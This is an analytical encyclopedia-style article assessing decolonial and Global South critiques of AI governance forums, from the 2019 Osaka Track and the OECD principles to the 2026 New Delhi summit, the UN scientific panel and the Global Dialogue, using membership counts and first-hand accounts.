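# Decolonial and Global South critiques of AI governance forums

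## What the decolonial critics argue

Governments, companies and experts settle norms for artificial intelligence in a handful of standing bodies and recurring meetings, the AI governance forums. Most of what they produce is soft law: principles and declarations that no court or regulator can enforce. The main forums are:

- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and some non-members have adopted them since.
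- The G20, a yearly meeting of leaders from large economies, India, Brazil and South Africa among them.
- The AI summits, a series that governments have hosted since 2023, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member state.

Some scholars from the Global South, or aligned with it, argue that AI governance forums leave out most of the world's countries and let Northern governments and firms decide which risks count. "Global South" is shorthand for countries, mostly former colonies, that hold less economic and political power. The critics trace the imbalance to "coloniality", their word for patterns of power that colonial rule created and that outlasted it.

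The critics make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that Southern countries have no seat where others write the norms. The second is that Southern countries attend and sign, while others draft the text and control the money. The third is that Northern technology firms set the agenda, regardless of which countries take part. A membership list can settle only the first claim, because a country can belong to a forum and lose every argument there, and a forum with equal membership could still spend its time on the concerns of a few companies in California.

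### Coloniality and its centres

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) aim to give people who build AI a working knowledge of decolonial theory. They take the idea of coloniality largely from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who located it in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They distinguish territorial decolonisation, the end of colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, the subject of their paper, which means undoing what that rule left behind in economics, language and habits of thought.

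Their main analytical tool is the model of metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre of power that sets rules and norms for the places that depend on it. Those places are the periphery, and they may contest the centre's authority. Mohamed and colleagues connect this theory about empires to the claim about Northern firms by applying the model to companies as well as states, with technology corporations as the metropole and consumers and civil society as the periphery.

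They then describe three forms of harm and illustrate them at five "sites". Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated systems to keep one social group beneath another. Its site is algorithmic decision-making, and examples include predictive policing in New Delhi and India's Aadhaar identity system. In an American case from the same paper, health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending to estimate need, so it rejected Black patients more often than white ones.

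Algorithmic exploitation covers industries that profit from people with little protection. One form is the labour of "ghost workers", many of them in former colonies, who label training data for low pay. The other is beta-testing, where a company tries unfinished software on the public of a country whose laws are too weak to stop it. The leading example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. Mohamed and colleagues say it developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, planning to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates fit this account better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted in August 2017, after the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election.

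Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules and policies concentrate assets or rights in a few hands. These critics see it in AI governance and in international development, where outsiders offer AI as a cure for social problems without giving the recipients any ownership of it.

### The Osaka Track and the OECD principles

On governance, Mohamed and colleagues ask whom AI norms protect and who has the standing to spread them. They cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. They also quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that developing countries will have to bargain with China or the United States, whichever supplies their AI software, and end up dependent on it.

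Their example is the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the "Osaka Track", which the paper describes as an international declaration on data flows, because they did not see their interests in it. This account is correct but incomplete, and the details greatly affect what the episode can prove.

All G20 members joined the main leaders' declaration at Osaka. The Osaka Track came from a separate, shorter statement, whose text appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019). It backed negotiations on electronic commerce among a subset of World Trade Organization (WTO) members, and it does not mention AI. It reflected the thinking of Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, whose slogan was "Data Free Flow with Trust". Abe wanted international rules that would let data move freely across borders, with better protection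 for personal information, intellectual property and cybersecurity (The Japan Times, 2019).

According to the trade journalist D. Ravi Kanth, the three countries refused first because they objected to the procedure. The WTO makes trade rules by consensus, so a single member can hold out for better terms. A "plurilateral" negotiation among willing members removes that leverage, because the others are eventually presented with a finished text. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, adds that developing countries feared losing "policy space". Backers of the talks wanted to prohibit data localisation laws, which make companies store data inside a country and are one tool for building a domestic digital industry. Japan had circulated the text beforehand on what analysts called a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

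Most of Kanth's sources are anonymous, and the Third World Network, which published the report, campaigns for developing countries on trade. Still, Indonesian officials said something similar on the record. Anya (2019), in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns*, quotes a foreign ministry director who feared that "countries mastering digital technology" would exploit Indonesians' personal data. A second official said Indonesia was still studying the tax questions and would keep joining the discussions.

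Osaka is therefore a poor example of the claimed absence, because all three countries had seats. The absent countries were those outside the G20, which the example does not cover.

The result on power is mixed. The three could neither stop the Osaka Track nor rewrite it. They did better in the main declaration, which needed their consent. In it, G20 (2019) leaders agreed that data flows must respect both domestic and international legal frameworks, reaffirmed the WTO's existing work programme on electronic commerce, and acknowledged the importance of bridging the digital divide. Kanth credits those passages to pressure from India, South Africa and, on some points, China. India also remained free to keep refusing. By August 2019 its government seemed ready to soften its localisation plans, which, as ISAS (2019) noted, American officials and companies had criticised. But in September 2020 the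 commerce minister was still rejecting Abe's idea on the ground that it was not well understood, as Inc42's *Can’t Allow Free Flow Of Data Across Countries* reported.

The South also split. Seventeen of the G20's twenty members signed, as did seven other countries. The signatories included Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Senegal, Thailand and Viet Nam. China also signed, although Palit (2019) judged its position on cross-border data to be close to that of the three members that refused. The rules suited American technology companies, but governments, led by Japan's, proposed them.

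Mohamed and colleagues give the OECD AI Principles only a few lines, though their concern there is arguably the stronger of the two. They fear path dependence, in which later countries copy the first rules written, whether or not those rules suit them. They describe the principles as "adopted and enforced" around the world, which is an overstatement because the principles are not binding. They do not use the example of Osaka, where the leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles taken from the OECD's in the same declaration that recorded the three countries' concerns about data. None of the three was an OECD member in 2019, so they endorsed a text that originated in an organisation they did not belong to, much as the metropole model would predict. This does not show that they would have written anything different, and the paper names no country that a copied guideline has harmed.

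*Decolonial AI* proposes three "tactics". In critical technical practice, an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre, engineers question the assumptions in their work while they do it. In reverse tutelage, the centre learns from the periphery, as when users exposed flaws in a toxicity-scoring system and its developers improved later versions. Mohamed and colleagues also want stronger political communities around AI, and they point to grassroots groups such as the Deep Learning Indaba. These tactics are advice for people who design AI and would not change who sits in the G20 or who drafts its texts.

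### Dependence on Western software

Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argues that Western technology monopolies resemble colonial powers in their desire to dominate and extract wealth. Corporations drive this newer colonialism by offering "solutions" to social problems, whereas governments drove the older kind largely by force. Birhane's clearest example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map the population density of most of Africa. Birhane argues that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's people and justified this as humanitarian aid.

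The argument about dependence is that imported software may fit local needs badly and also crowds out local products. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, which leaves Nigerian developers to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure comes from an activist website and covers all software, not only AI. Most countries import much of their software, so without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual Nigeria is.

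Several of Birhane's other examples only partly fit the colonial comparison. Vodafone, a British company, holds 40 per cent of Safaricom, the Kenyan mobile operator whose profits Birhane criticises, but the Kenyan state holds 35 per cent. Kenya's biometric identity scheme, which could exclude minorities who lack the necessary papers, is a government project. Zimbabwe's facial recognition technology came from China. Birhane acknowledges that the line between corporate and political power is "fuzzy", and says the target is a business model, not AI or even Western AI. Birhane presents a Kenyan researcher and her team's model for detecting disease in cassava plants as an example of AI done well.

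Only two of the examples come from a policy forum, the CyFyAfrica 2019 technology conference in Tangier. It drew ministers, diplomats, UN delegates and companies from more than 65 countries, most of them African or Asian. Birhane describes a race to get the continent "teched-up", in which enthusiasm drowned out the few people who raised possible harms. Birhane also objects to a talk by a UN counter-terrorism official who spoke only of Islamic groups, and counters with a figure for American mass shootings in 2019, though the document cited for it dates from 2017. The account of the mood in Tangier is one person's impression. If it is accurate, critical questions got little hearing even though Southern countries were in the majority, so more Southern seats would not have fixed the problem.

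### Why a seat may not be enough

By 2022, the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and others had taken up "inclusive AI governance" and were inviting Southern participants. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) applies to these forums the "paradox of participation", a term from earlier studies of development projects. The term describes inclusion that does not change who controls resources, sets the agenda or makes decisions, even if organisers can advertise how many delegates they invited.

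Numbers do come into Png's case. Citing an inventory of AI ethics guidelines, Png puts the share of AI policy frameworks that come from Europe and North America at 58 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for Africa. The larger complaint is about content. Northern discussions of risk, in Png's account, run from runaway AI and autonomous weapons to bias and transparency. They neglect several things:

- Infrastructure monopolies. More than twice as many countries in the South as in the North have no point where local networks connect directly to those of the big American platforms. Internet providers there pay more for access, while revenue-generating data flows north. Many African countries also have no national data centre and keep sensitive records on servers abroad.
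- Material supply chains, from the mining of cobalt, nickel and graphite to the water that server farms use and the waste they leave.
- Data labour. Annotation workers often come from countries with weak labour law, and some employers have withheld their pay.
- Beta-testing in places without safeguards, for which Png reuses the Cambridge Analytica case.

Png bases the charge of neglect on a reading of the literature, not on a count of how often these subjects appear on forum agendas. Png also notes exceptions. Mainstream discussion already included the energy used to train models, and a report for the European Parliament had acknowledged the damage from mining. Png calls environmental concerns "peripheral", which fits the evidence better than "absent". Even where a topic is missing, its absence does not prove that companies removed it.

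Png proposes three roles for Southern actors. They can challenge exclusionary rules. They can serve as experts on harm, because people who live with a system know things about it that a distant regulator does not. For example, a South African identity card means something different to citizens who remember apartheid's population register. They can also offer other ways of governing, including shared decision-making inside institutions, coalitions such as the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries at the UN), and data activism outside government. Png adds that forums should pay civil society for the advice they request.

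One of Png's cases complicates the idea of Southern representation. Two Kenyan groups, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, took their own government to court over its digital identity system. Giving Kenya's government a seat at a governance forum would not have given these groups representation.

### Binaries, China and African agency

The critics acknowledge the limits of their categories more openly than their opponents sometimes admit. Mohamed and colleagues warn that the distinction between metropole and periphery can be reduced to "West and the rest", and they say scholars should avoid speaking for the oppressed. Png considers "Global South" useful for building solidarity but too crude to capture the differences within it, since there are poor and subjugated people in rich countries and elites in poor ones.

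China is the hardest country to classify as Northern or Southern. Its companies compete with the American giants, and its standards and investment reach across the South. Png reports that some observers call China's Digital Silk Road neocolonial while others see it as an alternative to Western domination, and does not choose between them. Elsewhere in the paper, Png groups China with Western Europe and North America as a home of elite institutions that define AI's harms. A critic who counts China as Southern will find much more Southern power in AI governance than one who does not.

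Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns, and Png was at Oxford, both of which are metropoles on their own model. These affiliations do not make the argument wrong or show that DeepMind shaped it, and they state that the opinions are their own. A reader may still wonder about the choice of cases, because the paper describes abuses by Cambridge Analytica and Palantir by name but does not do the same for Google. Birhane was in Dublin, so all three texts came from British or Irish institutions, which fits Png's complaint that elite institutions get more of a hearing.

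The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to the decolonial frame itself. His book *Against Decolonisation* (2022) is about African philosophy, politics and culture, not AI. He accepts the word "decolonisation" in its original sense, a colony becoming self-governing, but rejects a second sense, in which a former colony must give up every idea or institution with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". He argues that anyone who demands this is denying that Africans can judge a foreign idea on its merits and make it their own, as the musician King Sunny Ade did with the electric guitar. He does not rule out colonialism as an explanation, but he asks scholars to specify in each case how it enters the explanation and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. Applied to AI, his objection would be that a Southern government that endorses the OECD principles may simply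 think they are good.

Some people do advocate decolonisation in the second sense. The reviewer in African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* had met the claim that Africans should renounce English names. Nyamnjoh (2024), reviewing *Against Decolonization*, thinks the book's real targets are Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni and the Latin American school of decoloniality, and that Táíwò hides them in the footnotes. *Decolonial AI* relies on these same writers, so the objection applies to it too.

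Thomas Meagher offers an answer in *For Modernity* (2023), on the Blog of the APA. He finds the case against the second sense conclusive but suggests another, in which one can oppose inheritances that still serve colonial ends without opposing everything colonisers touched. The AI critics mostly take this approach. Birhane does not reject Western technology. Mohamed and colleagues praise "creole technologies", imports that people adapt to their own uses, and say that colonialism was never only imposition. Png cites scholarship on the South as a neglected source of global norms.

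Táíwò's demand for specific causes is harder to meet. At Osaka, Indonesian officials attributed their abstention to data privacy and unsettled tax questions, and former colonies such as Brazil and Senegal signed the declaration that India refused to sign. Colonial history alone cannot account for that split. It may well help explain why only some countries had strong digital industries to defend, and Mohamed and colleagues cite economic research that ties present inequality to colonial activity. But none of the three texts compares the colonial explanation of AI governance with a rival one, such as market size or a late start in the industry. The claims about absence, power and agenda can be true even if the colonial explanation is wrong.

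## Who belongs to the forums

The Global South's absence from the forums is the easiest of the critics' claims to check, because it can be checked against lists of members, signatories and authors. Researchers have been counting the names on such lists since 2019, but they have not always counted the same thing, and some of the best-known figures are now out of date.

### The guidelines of 2019

*Decolonial AI* took its evidence of absence from a review by three researchers at ETH Zurich. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, in a search that ended on 23 April 2019. The documents came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, so the review counted who issued principles, not who belonged to any forum. The United States produced 20 and Britain 14, together two-fifths of the total. EU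 institutions and member states produced 19, Japan four, and India and the United Arab Emirates one each. No African or South American country had issued a document of its own.

Language may explain some of that gap. The researchers accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and searched Google with English keywords. That left out Spanish and Portuguese, the main languages of South America, as well as Chinese, and the list has nothing from China. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards English. But language cannot explain the whole gap, because many African governments publish in English or French and the search found nothing from them either.

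The list is also relevant to the claim that Northern firms set the agenda. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies wrote 18. All of the companies were based in Europe, the United States or Japan. However, a company can publish principles without getting anyone else to follow them.

All this is now out of date. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2022) reviewed 200 guidelines. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. A strategy is not quite an ethics guideline, but it is now wrong to cite the 2019 review as evidence that African governments have written nothing about AI.

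### Members and signatories

Okolo and Raji examine the international agreements individually. They prefer the term "Global Majority", a near-synonym for Global South that stresses how many people live there. They use it for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as ethnic minorities.

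By that definition, four OECD members belonged to the Global Majority in mid-2025: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. Okolo and Raji name five non-members that also follow the OECD AI Principles: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay. Eight of these nine countries are in Latin America, and none is in sub-Saharan Africa. The list leaves out countries that endorsed only the G20's version of the principles, such as India, Indonesia and South Africa.

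The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding treaty on AI. Okolo and Raji report that 16 countries had signed it by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority. The Council of Europe listed these 16 as 15 states and the European Union when Uruguay became the first Latin American signatory in September 2025. By June 2026, when Albania signed, the total had reached 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Uruguay was still the only one from Latin America, there was none from Africa, and only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, so it is not yet in force.

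Signatures are a poor guide to which states took part in the negotiations. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe did, and the Council lists five Latin American ones among them: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. One of those five has signed, compared with four of the other six. The four Latin American states that have not signed may dislike the text or may simply be slow, but they were not excluded from the drafting. By contrast, no African state took part, and the only Asian participants from outside the Council were Japan and Israel.

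By contrast, nearly every country in the world belongs to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Okolo and Raji put its membership at 194 states. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten of its principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. But the Recommendation is not legally binding, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

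### The 118 countries

The figure that critics now quote most comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that the UN Secretary-General had set up. Its members took seven international initiatives from outside the UN and checked which countries had endorsed each one:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
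- the drafting group for the Council of Europe treaty (2022–2024)
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller club of governments
- a 2023 statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven forums, and 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none. Another 44 had joined only one or two. All but one of the 118 were in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one forum.

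The count of 118 countries in none of the seven initiatives is more informative than the count of countries in all seven, because one of the seven was a G7 statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. The 118 doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on what the advisory body left out. The body excluded UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and including any of them would have brought the number close to zero. It also excluded regional agreements and did not count a country as taking part just because the African Union did. The count therefore omits the African Union's AI strategy and the guide that ten Southeast Asian governments adopted, both from 2024, as well as the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed at a summit in Rwanda in 2025. The figure measures how many countries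 are missing from interregional initiatives outside the UN, which is narrower than "left out of AI governance" but very close to what the critics complain about.

The number has already changed in the retelling. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026) gives it as "fully a hundred" and describes the seven initiatives as the most important ones, whereas the report presented them as a sample of prominent ones. Chesterman was the advisory body's principal researcher when it drafted the report. The number also dates from 2024, and the New Delhi summit of 2026 drew many more signatories than Bletchley had.

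### The guest list at Bletchley and the deals of 2026

Even Bletchley included countries from outside the global North. The British government chose the guests, and the 28 countries that signed the declaration alongside the EU included Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, as well as China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. In the UN count, only six African states were in any of the seven initiatives, and three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, took part through the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The others were South Africa through the G20, Egypt through the OECD principles, and Senegal through the Global Partnership on AI.

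Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 were much smaller. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United States nor China signed. The White House accord of September had only American members. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

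These are a different sort of agreement, in which companies make promises about their own systems. Given what happened in New Delhi, they don't show a general retreat from inclusion. But the systems are sold almost everywhere, and the countries that use them had no part in either deal, apart from the few governments that signed in Paris. The accord is better evidence for the claim about Northern firms than any summit list.

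### Forty experts

The UN's own answer to absence from the forums is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose job is to assess AI research and report every year. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists each member's nationality, so the members can be sorted by UN regional group and compared with the advisory body's count.

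| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives (2024) | Seats on the panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 15 |

"Others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The Western group has 15 per cent of the UN's members but 37.5 per cent of the seats, while Africa has 28 per cent of the members and 20 per cent of the seats. This distribution still favours the North, but far less than in the clubs.

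The imbalance is greater when the experts are counted by where they live. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, did this and found more than half the panel in Europe and North America, with nine members in the United States alone. Africa's count fell from eight to three. For example, the Senegalese member teaches at Princeton, the Egyptian in Zurich and the Nigerian in Canada. Kherroubi Garcia connects this to Africa's brain drain but does not think it makes these members any less Senegalese or Nigerian, and sees some value in the experience of having moved. Both counts are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a seat is meant for someone who knows a country or someone who works under its conditions.

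Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Oweke also describes a dispute over the panel's design, in which the bloc took part but lost much of the argument. The developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel's work, while the Northern governments refused any channel for government influence.

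### Why keep a forum small

There are respectable reasons to leave countries out. The fullest statement of them is in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Adan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Adan, who does not think these reasons are good enough, gives three arguments for small forums: a small and similar group agrees faster, most of the danger comes from the few countries that host the leading AI companies, and rules that those countries settle on tend to spread.

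The argument about danger has, if anything, become stronger since then. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, cite Stanford University's figures for 2025, when the United States received $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment and, with China, produced nearly all the significant models. But this is an argument for a forum of the United States and China, not for the clubs that exist. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, while Italy, which is far from the frontier of AI development, was party to all seven of the initiatives in the UN count. On capability alone, Italy would have little more claim to membership than Indonesia.

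Adan's example of how rules spread is the global minimum tax on companies, which began as a discussion within the OECD and the G20 and grew to include more than 130 countries. On its face, this weakens the critics' case, because it shows that a deal from a small group can win over most of the world. It does refute the claim that early exclusion always dooms an agreement.

But the critics' deeper complaint is about who designs the rules, and the example supports it. Southern members of the G20 such as India and Brazil had some part in the design, but most of the 130 joined a plan that others had begun. Kenya and Nigeria stayed out of the 2021 deal, and in December 2023 the General Assembly voted, on a proposal from African states, to start work on a separate UN tax convention. Counting the members after the expansion would have shown that hardly any countries were absent, but it would not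 have revealed this dispute over who designed the rules.

Adan argues for early inclusion mostly by appealing to the interests of rich countries. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, so a regime will eventually need the cooperation of countries that have little AI today. For some risks, one country's failure is enough to cause harm, for example if it doesn't stop the publication of software that helps design biological weapons. Excluded countries may turn to China. Southern experts also know things that Northern experts do not, for instance from labelling data. Adan ends with the argument that the decolonial critics would put first, which is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

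The practical argument about diffusion is sound, but diffusion is slower than it looks. Anyone can download some capable models now, yet Cai and Guan note that running and adapting them still takes chips and trained staff. Adan's historical evidence is weaker. Adan cites two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which "seemingly faltered" because they shut others out. But opposition inside the rich countries did much of the damage to both: France walked out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. The argument that people should have a say does not need such a precedent, and it is probably the strongest of the five.

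### Where the South begins

All of these totals depend on which countries count as Southern, some much more than others. Adan also counts four Southern members in the OECD, but includes Türkiye instead of Chile. Counting both makes five of the 38 members the OECD had at the time, so the conclusion still holds. The figure of 118 hardly changes either, because the UN's regional groups are not based on the label "Southern".

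The counts for the summits and the scientific panel depend more on which countries are classed as Southern. Eight of the 28 countries at Bletchley were Southern by a strict definition, or 12 if China, Türkiye and the two Gulf states are included. On the panel, nationals of African, Latin American, Caribbean and Asian countries hold 17 seats, excluding China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Adding China's two members brings the total to 19, almost half the panel. Cai and Guan, who work at Fudan University in Shanghai, treat China as one of three great powers in AI governance, alongside the United States and the EU, and not as part of the South. They include Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in the South, and doubt that a group with such different resources can act as a bloc.

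The counts are convincing evidence that most of Africa, Asia and the Pacific is absent from the forums, but they don't measure influence. Cai and Guan argue that Southern countries have the most say where the texts are least binding. UNESCO and the Council of Europe fit that pattern, but the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration don't, because neither is binding and few Southern countries were party to either. Chesterman points to a larger omission, which is that lists of states don't record the decisions of the handful of private companies that determine what advanced AI gets built and when it is released.

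Even a single seat can be hard to classify. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who is Ethiopian, is one of the panel's eight Africans and one of the three whom Kherroubi Garcia still counts as living in Africa. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

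## What happened inside the meetings

First-hand accounts and official statements are the best evidence of who spoke, who drafted the text and who chose the topics. Three meetings between July 2025 and July 2026 produced plenty of both. Most of the first-hand accounts are by researchers and campaigners who wanted more from the meetings than they got.

### A keynote in Geneva

AI for Good is a yearly summit in Geneva run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The ITU invited Abeba Birhane to give a keynote at the July 2025 summit on "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) writes that she sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. About two hours before the talk, the organisers told her they had flagged it and that she could either hold a fireside chat without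 slides or make cuts.

Going slide by slide, she removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also dropped a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data, as she told Goudarzi (2025) in *AI for good, with caveats*. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers first said she would have to withdraw, but they gave in about ten minutes later, and she delivered the keynote with that slide in it.

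The ITU replied that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints". Coda Story, which published a shorter version of Birhane's account, noted that the agency did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane also posted both versions of the slides online, so the main facts appear well supported.

The organisers' motive is less clear. They objected to material about a war that bitterly divides UN member states and to material about named companies, and either concern could have prompted them to act. Birhane offers no evidence that a company asked for anything, and the slide with the most company names stayed in. The episode shows that the organisers of a UN event would edit an invited critic's presentation at the last minute, but not how often they do this or on whose behalf.

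Birhane's laboratory also counted the speakers on the summit's main stage. Of 82 speakers, 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The other 37 presumably came mostly from governments and international bodies. Industry was therefore the largest group, though short of a majority, and had more than four times as many speakers as universities and civil society combined. AI for Good is partly a trade show, and governments do not negotiate texts there, so the count is better evidence of who gets a hearing than of who writes rules.

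All of this bears on the claim that firms set the agenda, but it has little to do with North and South. The count is by speakers' employer, not their country, and Birhane's complaint about corporate power would still apply if half the companies on stage had come from Lagos or São Paulo.

### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in its series and the first in the Global South, so it is a good test of what changes when a Southern government hosts.

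India's summit changed the agenda a great deal. Earlier summits had concentrated on frontier risks (those from the most capable AI systems), safety research and "public interest AI", according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. India's declaration had seven themes. One was "secure and trusted AI", and the others were wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient systems. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries, treats the summit as proof that their priorities can be central to global talks. It counted 92 signatory countries by March, compared with 28 at Bletchley.

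India won control of the summit text, which counts against the idea that Southern governments are always present without power, but the text commits its signatories to little. The United States signed it, although the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Davison, 2026, *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*). The companies' pledges to share data on how people use AI and to test systems in more languages are also voluntary.

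India's agenda also did not match that of the decolonial critics. Data labour, mining and infrastructure monopolies, which Png lists as neglected harms, appear in none of its seven headings. The big companies are happy to sell wider access to AI, and Hickok and colleagues warn that Southern countries could end up renting those companies' models.

Few African governments were represented. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the Ugandan digital policy group CIPESA, counted only two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles. Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. Eleven African countries endorsed the declaration, making up 12 per cent of the signatories. The African share was 11 per cent at Bletchley, where Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed and the list of signatories was less than a third as long.

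Nalwoga suspects that the hosts consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not suit them. Either is possible, but she also mentions a third explanation, that many of these governments lack the money to keep attending such meetings. Rwanda, which did invest in the process, co-chaired the working group on skills.

The Indian government accredited civil society's sessions, set up expert groups and opened the summit to the public, which was more than earlier hosts had done. Yet Hickok and colleagues, two of whom work at a Delhi law university, say that little of this reached the people writing the outcomes. Organisers kept civil society out altogether on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and executives. The terms of inclusion, they write, "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They call this a "participation paradox", which is nearly Png's phrase.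 Several delegates also told Davison that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels.

In New Delhi, though, a Southern government was doing the granting. The metropole-periphery model explains this poorly, because India's government was asserting the South's claims against richer states while keeping its own critics out of the hall. It was also courting the companies, and Hickok and colleagues describe the summit's lasting image as Modi holding hands with a row of mostly American chief executives.

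### The UN Global Dialogue

Attendance was broad at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Three days before it opened, two Southern civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a *Joint statement* (2026). They argued that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, that communities in the South supply the labour, minerals, land and water, and that the resulting order "lacks legitimacy". Here China is on the side of the powerful. They asked the Dialogue to:

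- end "AI extractivism", their word for that one-sided supply
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from environmental law and asks more of the countries that did most to cause a problem and can best afford to fix it
- deal with corporate impunity along the chain of companies that produce data and AI
- design rules on data that lead to global equity
- invest in public computing power for the whole world.

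The co-chairs wrote a summary of the meeting, and CADE reports that its recurring themes were divides in access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. The summary partly acknowledged the coalitions' fifth demand by noting calls for more investment in computing power, but this commits no one to pay for it. The co-chairs also wrote that developing countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI, and not merely access to it. Nearly every country had a seat at the Dialogue, but the General Assembly had set it up for discussion, so delegates could not have adopted the five demands even if they had all agreed with them. The few promises that leading developers have made to governments came from much smaller gatherings, such as the Paris Call and the White House accord.

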